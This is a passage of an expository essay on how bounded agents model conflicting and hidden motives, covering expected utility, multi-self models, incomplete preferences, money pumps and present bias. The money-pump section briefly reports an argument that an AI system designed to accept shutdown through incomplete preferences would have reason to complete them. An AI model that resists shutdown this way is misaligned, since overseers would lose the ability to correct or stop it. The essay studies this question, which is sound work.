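# How bounded agents model their own conflicting and hidden motives

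## What standard theory assumes about self-knowledge

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, an organisation or a program, chooses or ought to choose among options when it may not know what each will lead to. Economists and philosophers usually assume that the agent has a single set of preferences and knows what they are. Both assumptions seem doubtful for people, who want incompatible things and are sometimes surprised by what they turn out to want. Researchers in economics, philosophy, psychology and logic have built theories that drop one of these assumptions, and a few that drop both. Much of this work concerns bounded agents, which have limited information, memory and computing power. This raises the questions of how much such an agent can know about its own motives and how well it can act without knowing them.

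### The standard agent

The agent in the textbook model has a set of options, beliefs about what each option may lead to (in the form of probabilities), and a utility function, which is a rule giving each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. That total is the option's expected utility. For an option P with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

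V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a bet that loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability. If the agent values money euro for euro, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. The same bet with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth 0, so the agent prefers the first. An agent that minds losing €10 as much as it would enjoy winning €30 values the first bet at −5 and would rather not play.

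In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that utilities can be assigned to the options of any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it has ever thought of a number. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its comparisons must not run in a circle. If it ranks one option above a second and the second above a third, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to it as the middle one. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must leave their ranking unchanged. Doubts about self-knowledge bear most on the requirement that the agent can compare any two options, since a person may not know which of two lives she would prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this requirement more as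 a mathematical convenience than as a principle of rationality, and some versions of the theory do without it.

The economist Paul Samuelson went further with revealed preference, an approach that starts from what agents choose rather than what they think. If an agent takes tea when coffee is also on offer, the observer records that it prefers tea to coffee. If its choices are consistent enough, the observer can build a utility function from them without asking the agent anything. On this reading, the agent needs no self-knowledge. But in *Preferences*, the sociologist Jeremy Freese (2008) points out that we infer what other people want from their behaviour, which is what we hoped their wants would explain.

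Self-knowledge matters once an agent has to learn, plan or deal with others. When an agent learns by Bayes' rule, its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, and forecasters predict rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. A forecast of rain then raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The hypothesis can also be about the agent itself. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2001) describe a person who tends to forget bad news about himself and knows it. By Bayes' rule, when he remembers no bad news, he should allow for the chance that he has forgotten some.

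Game theory studies how agents deal with one another. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. John Nash worked with games in which, according to Econlib, each player knows the other players' preferences. John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games in which they don't. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, each must guess the other's costs, then guess what the other guesses about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before play begins that gives each player a type, which represents its payoffs and its information. Both players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own draw.

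In Harsanyi's model, each player always knows its own type. He says he assumes that players know their own payoffs in order to simplify, and notes that the opposite assumption would add still more complicated chains of expectations. A player can still be ignorant of some feature of its payoffs if everyone else is too, in which case it averages over the possibilities and treats the average as its payoff.

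Averaging seems harmless for a single choice. A diner who has never tried oysters can weigh the chance of liking them against the chance of not, as she would weigh the chance of rain. Averaging is less harmless when she can order one oyster and find out, or when the unknown motive will determine a later choice on which her present plan depends. A person planning a month without alcohol needs to know whether he will still be keeping to the plan in the third week, not just an average figure for his willpower. Economists who study such cases still use Harsanyi's term "type", but they drop his assumption that agents know their own type. They use the term for the true value of some characteristic, such as willpower, that the agent may not know. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a departure from the usual practice, in which agents "know their own abilities and basic preferences".

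### Simon's bounded agent

The best-known attack on the standard agent began with its knowledge of the world, not its knowledge of itself. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that "economic man" must have near-complete knowledge of his circumstances, a stable and well-organised set of preferences, and enough skill in computation to find the best option open to him. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. The paper doesn't use the term "bounded rationality", which first appeared, according to Competition Policy International, in his 1957 book *Models of Man*.

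Simon's main simplification is to replace the fine scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by the agent's aspiration level. His example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next, so he can't compare them all and pick the highest. He instead takes the first offer that meets his aspiration level, which means he may accept $16,000 even though $25,000 would be better.

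The aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, so the agent will probably find something acceptable eventually. The agent may also widen its search after a failure. Looking for an acceptable option can greatly reduce the number of possibilities an agent has to examine. Simon tried a version of the procedure on two chess positions, looking for a good move rather than the best one. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

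Stopping early differs from optimising with the cost of search included, because a real seller can't do the calculation that would justify it. If he knew the probability of every future offer, he could work out the best price to hold out for on each day, which equals what he can expect to get if he refuses today and sets his later prices optimally. Simon derives this result in an appendix and then observes that to use it, the seller would have to know the distribution of offers in every remaining period. A real seller instead sets a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts.

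Standard theory assumes that an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. But thinking takes effort, even when no information is missing. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

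### The same limits, turned inward

Simon's account deals almost entirely with what the agent doesn't know about its options and outcomes, such as what offers will come or where a chess move leads. But to choose, the agent must also know its own motives, and it has only its own limited mind to study them with. In discussing the constraints that a decision-maker must take as given, Simon allows that part of its "environment" may lie within its own skin. He has bodily limits and computing capacity in mind there, and he doesn't go on to develop a theory of self-knowledge, though two of his remarks come close to one.

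The first remark concerns an agent with several values and no common measure for them, such as a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. The standard remedy is to assume rates at which she would trade each value for the others. Simon argues that in general the agent has no such rates. In his model, she sets a separate aspiration level for each value and accepts a job that meets them all, so she can choose without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The other remark, about learning, is that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

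More than twenty years later, James March's *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) made the general point that a choice rests on two guesses, one about its consequences and one about the chooser's future preferences. March wrote that work on bounded rationality had dealt with the first guess, and that behavioural studies had only recently taken up the second.

People may not have to search for a present thirst as they search for a buyer, because they feel it. That argument is much less convincing for next month's thirst, for how two wants will weigh against each other when both arise, or for the memory of a past craving, which Bénabou and Tirole think people recall poorly once they have calmed down. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty, since, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes, no one can check all their beliefs for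 consistency. How far feeling gives people access to the real causes of their choices is a question for experiments on introspection rather than armchair argument.

### A smoker who says she wants to stop

A woman smokes ten cigarettes a day and says she wants to stop. She has said so for two years. What is going on?

A smoker may have two motives that rank her options differently. She wants to be healthy at sixty, which favours stopping, but she also wants the cigarette in her hand, which favours lighting it. She may be fully aware of this conflict. Her preferences can also conflict over time. Present bias, an extra weight on whatever is immediate, can make tomorrow look like the better day to quit. Changing her mind in this way doesn't violate the conditions for a utility function, because they apply to preferences at a single moment.

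Or some of her motives may be opaque, meaning that she cannot observe them directly. She may attribute her smoking to nicotine when much of the pull comes from spending ten minutes outside with a colleague she likes. Or she may know about the craving but not how strong it will be on the fourth day. Opacity can exist without conflict. If she also wants, without realising it, to please a father who hates smoke, the hidden motive and the open one both favour stopping. A person in conflict who understands her position can use commitment, an act that removes or penalises a later option, such as promising a friend €200 if she smokes before June. A person who misjudges her own motives first needs evidence, because without it she may bind herself against the wrong temptation.

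A smoker's self-model is her representation of her motives and of how she will act. It might include the thought "I want to stop, and I could do it if work were quieter." An economist who studies her is a theorist, an outside observer whose model of her may look quite different from her own. A strict follower of revealed preference would record that she prefers smoking, because she smokes. Another theorist might give her two sets of preferences, or a craving that rises with stress. Such a model could predict her purchases very well even if nothing in her head resembled it.

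A person's self-model can be false and still change what she does. If she is sure she can resist temptation, she keeps the tempting item in a kitchen drawer. Bénabou and Tirole describe the opposite case, in which a person who expects to give in sees no point in trying to resist and indulges at once. To predict what either person will do, a theorist has to represent both what they believe about themselves and what is true of them.

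Self-models also differ in form. A self-model is finite if it has limited size and so leaves out some of what it describes. It is legible if it is short and explicit enough for the person or someone else to state, check and use in planning. A smoker's rule "I smoke when I drink, so no bars until March" is legible. Her friends can hold her to it, and if she smokes over coffee, she learns that it is incomplete. She also feels an unease on certain afternoons that draws on years of half-remembered lapses and is a fairly reliable sign that she is about to smoke. This sense of herself is finite too, since her brain has limited size, but it isn't legible because she couldn't write it down. The limits that Simon described give a reason to expect finite self-models, but expecting legible ones requires a further argument.

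An agent and a theorist can also need different things. An economist might predict smokers' behavior well by assuming that each has a two-line self-model, even though none of them does. A smoker might depend on a rule that an economist with complete records of the smoker's purchases could ignore. So there are two claims to test. The first is that an agent needs a finite, legible self-model to choose and plan well. The second is that a theorist needs to attribute such a model to the agent to explain or predict what it does.

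## Conflicting motives held at the same time

A theorist who thinks the smoker is torn between pleasure and health can give her a utility function for each. Suppose she can carry on as she is, stop, or cut down to two cigarettes a day. On a scale from 0 to 10, carrying on scores 10 for pleasure and 0 for health, stopping scores 0 for pleasure and 10 for health, and cutting down scores 4 for both. This is a simple multi-self model, which represents one agent as several decision-makers with different preferences. Here the decision-makers are two motives she has at the same time. Conflicts between what she wants now and what she will want next week require different models.

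The scores don't settle what she will do until the theorist adds a rule for combining them. The most familiar rule is a weighted sum. If pleasure has a weight of w and health has the rest, an option's overall score is

U = w × (pleasure score) + (1 − w) × (health score)

With w at 0.7, carrying on scores 7, cutting down 4 and stopping 3, so she carries on. But U is a single utility function, so an agent who maximises it is just the standard agent. She may feel torn, but her choices would not distinguish her from a house buyer who weighs price against size. Multi-self models add something only when the agent has no fixed weights, as Simon suspected was true of people comparing jobs.

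### Majority rule among motives

An agent can choose between two options without weighting its criteria by taking the one that wins on more of them. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1954) argued that people sometimes choose this way, and that it can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

May's experiment was small and informal, as Moscati recounts in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004). He described three imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z, to 62 college students. The partners differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth:

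| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw the three partners only two at a time, on separate occasions, and had to pick one from each pair. A student who picks the partner who is better on more criteria will choose x over y, because x is cleverer and richer, and y over z, because y is cleverer and more beautiful. But she will also choose z over x, because z is more beautiful and richer. Her choices form a cycle even though each criterion ranks the partners in a consistent order. People who study elections call this the paradox of voting, and May's idea was to look for it within one person.

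He found this cycle in 17 of the 62 students, or 27 per cent. No utility function can represent their choices, because it would have to assign x a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x.

Guessing is unlikely to explain May's 17 circles, because all of them ran in the direction that majority rule predicts. A student who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce one of eight patterns, two of which are circles, one in each direction. If the whole class had guessed, there would have been about eight circles in each direction. Several economists complained that May should have let students call two partners equal, but indifferent students who picked at random would also have produced circles in both directions.

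The sociologist Arnold Rose tried in 1957 to show that such circles mostly result from carelessness. He asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. Moscati reports 341 circular patterns in the first round and 336 in the second, but more than 90 per cent of the first-round circles did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had originally ranked very close together. Rose's result is a good reason to distrust a circle found by searching through thousands of comparisons. It gives less reason to distrust May's, because Rose had not built his list so that three criteria would conflict.

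May's experiment supports the conclusion that some people have circular preferences when criteria conflict in the right way. There must be at least three criteria, because with only two, a majority means that both agree. May claimed much more than he had shown, writing that utility theory could not reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, "even to an approximation". The other 45 students made choices that fit an ordinary ranking, and the economist Hendrik Houthakker, surveying the field in 1961, called May's results "encouraging" for the standard assumption.

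Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, got a stronger effect with gambles designed for the purpose. In a simple example of the principle behind their design, lottery A pays €2, €4 or €9 with equal chances, B pays €1, €6 or €8, and C pays €3, €5 or €7. All three pay €5 on average, but with independent draws, A has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than B, as B does against C and C does against A. A person who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that such a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice over their lotteries, even after they allowed for random error. Because they chose lotteries likely to produce cycles, their result can't be used to estimate how often cycles arise in ordinary life.

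### Unanimity and its gaps

A more cautious rule counts one option as better than another only if no motive ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This rule can't produce a cycle. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, some motive would rank x above y. That motive would also rank y no lower than z, and z no lower than x, so it would rank x above itself, which is impossible.

Under a unanimity rule, the smoker prefers one option to another only if both her motives rank it higher. Her motives rank every pair of her three options in opposite orders, so she has no preference between any of them. Her preferences are incomplete, which is not the same as being indifferent. If she were indifferent between stopping and carrying on, an extra €10 for stopping would make her prefer stopping. With incomplete preferences it needn't, because stopping with the €10 still scores far below carrying on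 in terms of pleasure.

Incomplete preferences violate utility theory's requirement that an agent can compare any two options. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that this requirement was "perhaps the most questionable" in the theory. He thought it was inaccurate about real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. He showed that an agent who meets the other requirements still has a limited kind of utility function. When she prefers one option to another, the function gives the preferred option a higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean she prefers that option.

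Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard conditions apart from completeness, some set of utility functions represents them exactly. The agent finds a gamble P at least as good as a gamble Q if and only if P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's under every utility function in the set.

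The proof needs a technical condition on the outcomes, which any finite list meets. In the smoker's example, the theorist worked out the smoker's preferences from two motives, whereas here the theorist starts with preferences and constructs utility functions to fit them. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent chooses as if she had several motives and required them to agree.

A theorist also cannot count a person's motives by counting the utility functions that represent her preferences. Suppose she prefers one option to another exactly when it ranks higher on two functions, one for pleasure and one for health. Adding the average of the two as a third function leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because any option that ranks higher on both also ranks higher on their average.

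An agent may be unable to compare two options for several reasons. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) describes people who regard more than one utility function as a reasonable basis for a decision and can't decide when those functions conflict. In *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, the two selves are an optimist and a pessimist about the same uncertain prospects, so they disagree about how to assess risks rather than about what to want. An agent with only one motive may also be unable to compare two options because it hasn't finished thinking about them.

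### Choosing before the conflict is settled

A person with incomplete preferences still has to act. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013) that orthodox decision theory offers her no guidance except to complete her preferences. They think the theory should change, since such preferences are very common in ordinary life.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for choosing when one's values conflict, and set it out at length in *Hard Choices* (1986). He thought that people often have to act before they have resolved such a conflict, and that they shouldn't pretend otherwise. His agent keeps a set of utility functions that it has not ruled out, including every weighted average of the ones in conflict. An option is admissible if at least one function in the set ranks it highest among the available options. If several options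 are admissible, the agent can use a further criterion to choose among them, such as which has the least bad worst outcome, without committing itself to a view about which value matters more.

Levi's rule excludes cutting down for the smoker. If pleasure has weight w, carrying on scores 10w and stopping scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5. Cutting down always scores 4, so it never comes top. Unanimity alone would not exclude it, because neither of the other options beats it on both motives. If cutting down scored 6 on each motive, it would come top whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Levi's rule would allow it.

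The rule is practical because she doesn't have to decide how much pleasure is worth how much health. Because the rule covers every possible weight, measuring health on a scale ten times as long would leave the same options admissible. But it can't be reduced to comparisons of two options at a time. Suppose that stopping is impossible for now, and that cutting down still scores 4. Cutting down then scores highest for any w below 0.4, so she may choose it over carrying on. Once stopping becomes possible, cutting down is no longer admissible, and she may carry on instead. If she were maximizing a single utility function with no ties, she would never switch from cutting down to carrying on just because stopping had become possible.

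### Money pumps

Many economists and philosophers think that cycles and gaps are mistakes, because someone could exploit an agent who has them. To see how this works for cycles, suppose a person ranks three flats the way May's 17 students ranked marriage partners, and lives in x. She prefers z to x, so she pays €1 to swap. She prefers y to z, so she pays another €1, and she prefers x to y, so she pays a third. She is back in x and has lost €3. This is called a money pump, and in principle it could continue until she had no money left. The argument is about what a sensible person would do, so the students' choices are still evidence of what people actually do.

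An agent with incomplete preferences may be open to a similar money pump. Suppose a woman can't compare teaching with law, and has an offer of a teaching job with a €500 bonus. If she is willing to swap whenever she has no preference, she might swap this offer for the law job, and then swap the law job for the same teaching job without the bonus. She would then be worse off by every motive she has.

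She can easily defend herself by remembering what she gave up and refusing any trade that would leave her worse off by every motive than she was before. In this case she would take the law job and stay there. A simpler policy is to trade only when some motive gains and none loses. Under that policy she would never have left teaching. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built a general account around the simpler policy in an online essay called *Why Subagents?* He uses "subagents" for the decision-makers inside a multi-self model, and his model agent is a committee whose members each have a veto. Such an agent keeps what it has whenever the members disagree. Nobody can money-pump it, even though it has no single utility function. Wentworth meant the model to cover financial markets as well as minds, since no trader in a market has to accept a trade that makes him worse off.

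Four years later he changed his mind. The AI researcher Nate Soares had persuaded him that a committee of this kind, though safe from sure losses, misses gains that it could have had. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recounts the dispute. Wentworth and a colleague set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the example of two people who share a pizza and must both agree to any change of topping. Their utilities are:

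| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If each uses his veto, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

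The bargain fails if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Suppose three offers in four are pepperoni for anchovy. David would then give way three times as often as John, and his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this with a lottery. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one third. They now eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom entirely. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

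Wentworth and his colleague conclude that some gaps in an agent's preferences are unstable. If an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either, it can gain by committing in advance to fill the gap. Once it has filled every such gap, it behaves as though it had a single utility function. This conclusion was unwelcome to some people working on AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would accept being shut down, but if the argument is right, such a system would have a reason to complete them.

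The paper describes its argument as informal and lists several weaknesses. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find terms that suit them both. The argument also depends heavily on their looking ahead when they make the bargain but not when they trade.

An agent that looks ahead while it trades can do well without filling the gaps in its preferences. If it has mushroom and can see that taking anchovy now will lead to pepperoni later, it can accept both swaps, because every motive ranks pepperoni above mushroom. It needs only a rule against choosing a plan when another available plan is better by every motive. If offered a straight choice between anchovy and pepperoni, it may still take either. An agent that never looks ahead also has no reason to change, because it won't notice the pepperoni it missed. Incomplete preferences are therefore easier to defend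 than cyclic ones. The agent's loss comes from deciding one step at a time, and a designer who wanted to protect a short-sighted agent from that loss might well fill in its preferences beforehand.

A person's motives can't bargain with each other directly, so the smoker would have to set the terms herself, perhaps by allowing cigarettes at weddings and none at work. To find terms that serve both pleasure and health, she would need some idea of how much is at stake for each on each kind of occasion, and how often those occasions arise. The pizza example assumes this fairly demanding self-knowledge.

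### What several motives can't explain

A theory that fits any behaviour predicts nothing, so if a theorist can attribute several motives to an agent, it matters whether any behaviour could show the attribution to be wrong.

The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner who chooses salmon over steak, but switches to steak when he learns that the restaurant also has snails. His choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition by which an agent who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. It takes two rankings of the dishes to explain his choices. He might rank salmon first in a restaurant he distrusts and steak first in a good one, and take snails on the menu as a sign that the restaurant is good.

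In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler ask how much behavior this kind of explanation can account for. They start with a choice function, which records the one option an agent takes from each possible menu. A collection of rankings explains the choice function if, for every menu, at least one of the rankings puts the chosen option above the others. Apesteguia and Ballester explain in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (2008) that it is as if the agent sorted menus into groups and used a different ranking for each group.

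With three options, two rankings can explain any pattern of choices. If the agent picks a from the full menu of a, b and c, the first ranking puts a at the top and orders b and c to match the agent's choice between them. This explains every choice except picking b over a or c over a, and a second ranking with a at the bottom explains those.

For the diner, a is steak. If he also prefers both main courses to snails, the first ranking is steak, salmon, snails, and the second is salmon, snails, steak.

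Kalai and colleagues showed that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any agent's choices among n options, however erratic, and that some choice functions need all n − 1. It is easier to see why n rankings are enough, because each option can have a ranking that puts it first, which applies to every menu from which the agent chooses that option. An agent with 20 options faces 1,048,555 possible menus of two or more, and 19 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among them, even a random one. If two rankings explained them all, we would have learned something important about the agent. Kalai and colleagues therefore proposed judging such an explanation by the smallest number of rankings it needs.

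A defender of multi-self models could object that these examples let the theorist switch rankings from menu to menu without giving a reason. A serious model would specify how the agent combines its motives and use the same rule for every menu. Would such a model rule out any pattern of choices?

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that it usually would not. They study models in which a fixed rule combines several utility functions and a motive's influence can depend on the menu. Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about cheapness and safety, and each motive is weighted by the gap between the best and worst scores for it among the flats on offer. Flat A scores 3 for cheapness and 0 for safety, and flat B scores 0 and 2. The gaps are 3 and 2, so A gets 3 × 3 = 9, B gets 2 × 2 = 4, and she takes A. Then she sees flat C, which costs the same as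 B but is in a rough area and scores −3 for safety. The safety gap grows to 5, which raises B's total to 5 × 2 = 10, while A's remains 9. She now takes B, although C is no cheaper than B and less safe.

This rule makes definite predictions as long as she has only those two motives. But Ambrus and Rozen show that if the theorist can add as many motives as he likes, the rule typically has no testable implications, even when he has stated it in full. *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), an early version of their work, states that under any rule in the class they study, a theorist can reproduce any choice function with some finite number of selves.

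In the working paper that preceded their published article, Ambrus and Rozen also measured an agent's irrationality by counting its violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they called "mistakes". They called the selves' utility functions "reasons", and showed that a theorist generally needs at most five reasons for every mistake. The flat-hunter made one mistake, so five reasons would be enough, though two sufficed. Someone who made ten mistakes might require as many as fifty.

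The bound assumes that the rule for combining utilities satisfies a few simple properties and is scale-invariant, which means roughly that the units of utility don't affect the choice. The flat-hunter's rule is scale-invariant because doubling every score would quadruple every total and leave the order unchanged. The result also allows for exceptional cases. Five is a maximum, so the result doesn't show that anyone has five motives for each inconsistency. It does show that the number of motives a theorist needs grows only in proportion to the number of inconsistencies he wants to explain. He can therefore add a few motives each time the agent does something surprising and never run into a contradiction.

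Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Researchers can count the members of a household or committee but not a person's motives, though they can at least specify the motives before looking at the person's choices. May did this by giving his students three criteria and telling them how each partner ranked on each. Majority rule then predicted a cycle of preferences in only one direction, so if the 17 students' preferences had run in the other direction, they would have been evidence against his explanation.

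## Conflict between present and future selves

A theorist can keep a multi-self model testable by stating in advance what each self wants. Economists who study conflict over time do this by assuming that the selves are one person at different dates, and that they all want the same things except that each puts extra weight on its own date. For example, a smoker wants on Monday evening to get through Tuesday without a cigarette, but on Tuesday morning she wants one.

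### Plans that the planner will disobey

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that a person who makes the best plan he can today usually won't follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. People tend to give a pleasure less weight the further off it is. These weights change as the dates get closer, so the plan that was best last month may no longer be the best one.

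A person does keep to the plan if the weight he gives a pleasure falls by the same proportion for each extra year of waiting. Suppose a man in 1956 divides some money between 1957 and 1958, and gives a pleasure in 1958 nine-tenths as much weight as the same pleasure in 1957. If he discounts at a constant rate, he will use the same ratio when 1957 arrives and leave the division unchanged. Strotz proved that when discounting depends on how far off a pleasure is, only a constant rate guarantees this. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close in time, and gave the example of someone who decides to quit smoking "after the week-end".

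A person who expects to change his mind can "precommit", or bind himself in advance. Strotz took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have used. A person who has no way to bind himself can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those he will actually carry out. For example, a smoker who knows she won't last until the evening without a cigarette might aim to hold out until lunchtime.

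Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

In a 1978 paper on what he called "egonomics", the economist Thomas Schelling described a dieter or a smoker as two selves, one straight and one wayward, who take turns being in charge. He asked how the straight self could use its turn to restrain the other. It might throw the cigarettes away, or arrange a delay between wanting one and getting one. Schelling also recommended bright-line rules. "No cigarettes" is easier to enforce than "fewer cigarettes" because either self can tell whether the rule has been kept, so the wayward self can't argue about what counts as breaking it.

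### One number for present bias

Most economists who work on these problems now use a simpler kind of discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to study how much one generation saves for the next, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in the 1990s. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), used it to explain procrastination. The agent ranks plans by

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

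where u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period from now, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary constant-rate discounting. The factor β is present bias, which marks down everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion. If β is 1, the agent never changes her mind without new information. If β is below 1, she may, because each date escapes the markdown when it becomes the present.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Suppose each hour has a disutility of 1, δ is 1 and β is 0.6. On February 1, the discounted disutility is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for the early date and 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for the later one, so anyone would choose April 1. On April 1, the disutility is the full 7 for doing the job that day but still 4.8 for putting it off.

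The smoker's case works the same way. Suppose that abstaining on Tuesday causes her 6 units of discomfort that day and brings benefits worth 8 later, and that smoking is worth 0. Let δ again be 1 and β be 0.6. On Monday, both the discomfort and the benefits lie in the future, so abstaining is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2, and she resolves to abstain. On Tuesday, the discomfort is immediate, so she discounts only the benefits. Abstaining is now worth −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, so she smokes.

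### What she believes about her own bias

Her plans on Monday depend on what she expects to do on Tuesday. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two extreme cases. A sophisticated agent knows her β, while a naive agent believes that her future selves will have no present bias at all. In a later paper, they filled in the cases between with a believed present bias, β̂, which is the value of β that the agent expects her future self to have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has a β̂ somewhere between the two. This single number is the whole of the agent's self-model. (She might also be unsure of her β and spread her belief over several values, as people do in some of Bénabou and Tirole's models.)

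On Monday, the smoker predicts that abstaining on Tuesday will be worth −6 + 8β̂ to her when Tuesday comes. She therefore expects to give in only if β̂, her estimate of β, is below 0.75, where a lower value means a stronger bias. Her true β is 0.6, so an estimate of 0.7 understates her bias but still correctly predicts that she will smoke. An estimate of 0.8 also understates her bias, and it wrongly predicts that she will abstain. She can predict this decision correctly with an inaccurate self-model, as long as β̂ is below 0.75.

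The same error can matter a great deal on another task. Suppose a man whose β is also 0.6 has to fill in a tax form. The boredom, which he feels on the day he does it, is as bad for him as a fine of 5. Each day of delay adds 1 to a fine that he will pay much later, and on day 30 he must do the form. Today he weighs doing it now at 5 and doing it tomorrow at 0.6 × (5 + 1) = 3.6, so he prefers tomorrow. He would even accept a wait of three days, at 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, but not a wait of four, at 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

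If he knows his β, he can work backwards from the deadline. On days 27, 28 and 29, he would wait for day 30. On day 26, he would face a four-day wait, so he would fill in the form at once. By the same reasoning, he would do it on days 22, 18 and so on down to day 2, which is when he actually does it. If he is naive, he thinks each day that he will do it tomorrow, and he does it on day 30.

Now suppose his β̂ is 0.7. He believes that his future selves will accept a wait of two days (0.7 × 7 = 4.9) but not three (0.7 × 8 = 5.6). He therefore always expects to complete the form within three days, which is a wait he will accept. So he waits every day until day 30 and pays the same fine as a man unaware of his bias.

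O'Donoghue and Rabin found that in tasks like this one, where the unpleasant part comes first, a sophisticated person always does at least as well as a naive one. Even a tiny present bias can seriously harm a naive person. Her selves at different dates may disagree about what harms her, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that most of their comparisons hold, at least roughly, from every self's point of view.

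Accurate self-knowledge can be harmful when the reward comes first. Suppose a man has a bottle of wine that will give him 4 units of pleasure if he opens it this year, 6 next year, 9 the year after and 14 in the fourth year. With a β of 0.6, he will open it in the third year if he still has it, because 9 is more than 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. If he is naive, he doesn't foresee this, and waits through the first two years for the 14. If he is sophisticated, he knows that waiting in the second year would bring him only the 9, which is worth 5.4 to him then, so he would take the 6. In the first year he therefore compares 4 with 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and opens the bottle, getting 4 from his wine where the naive man gets 9. The sophisticated man resembles Bénabou and Tirole's person who indulges at once because he expects to give in anyway, except that the sophisticated man's pessimism is correct.

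### Paying to be bound

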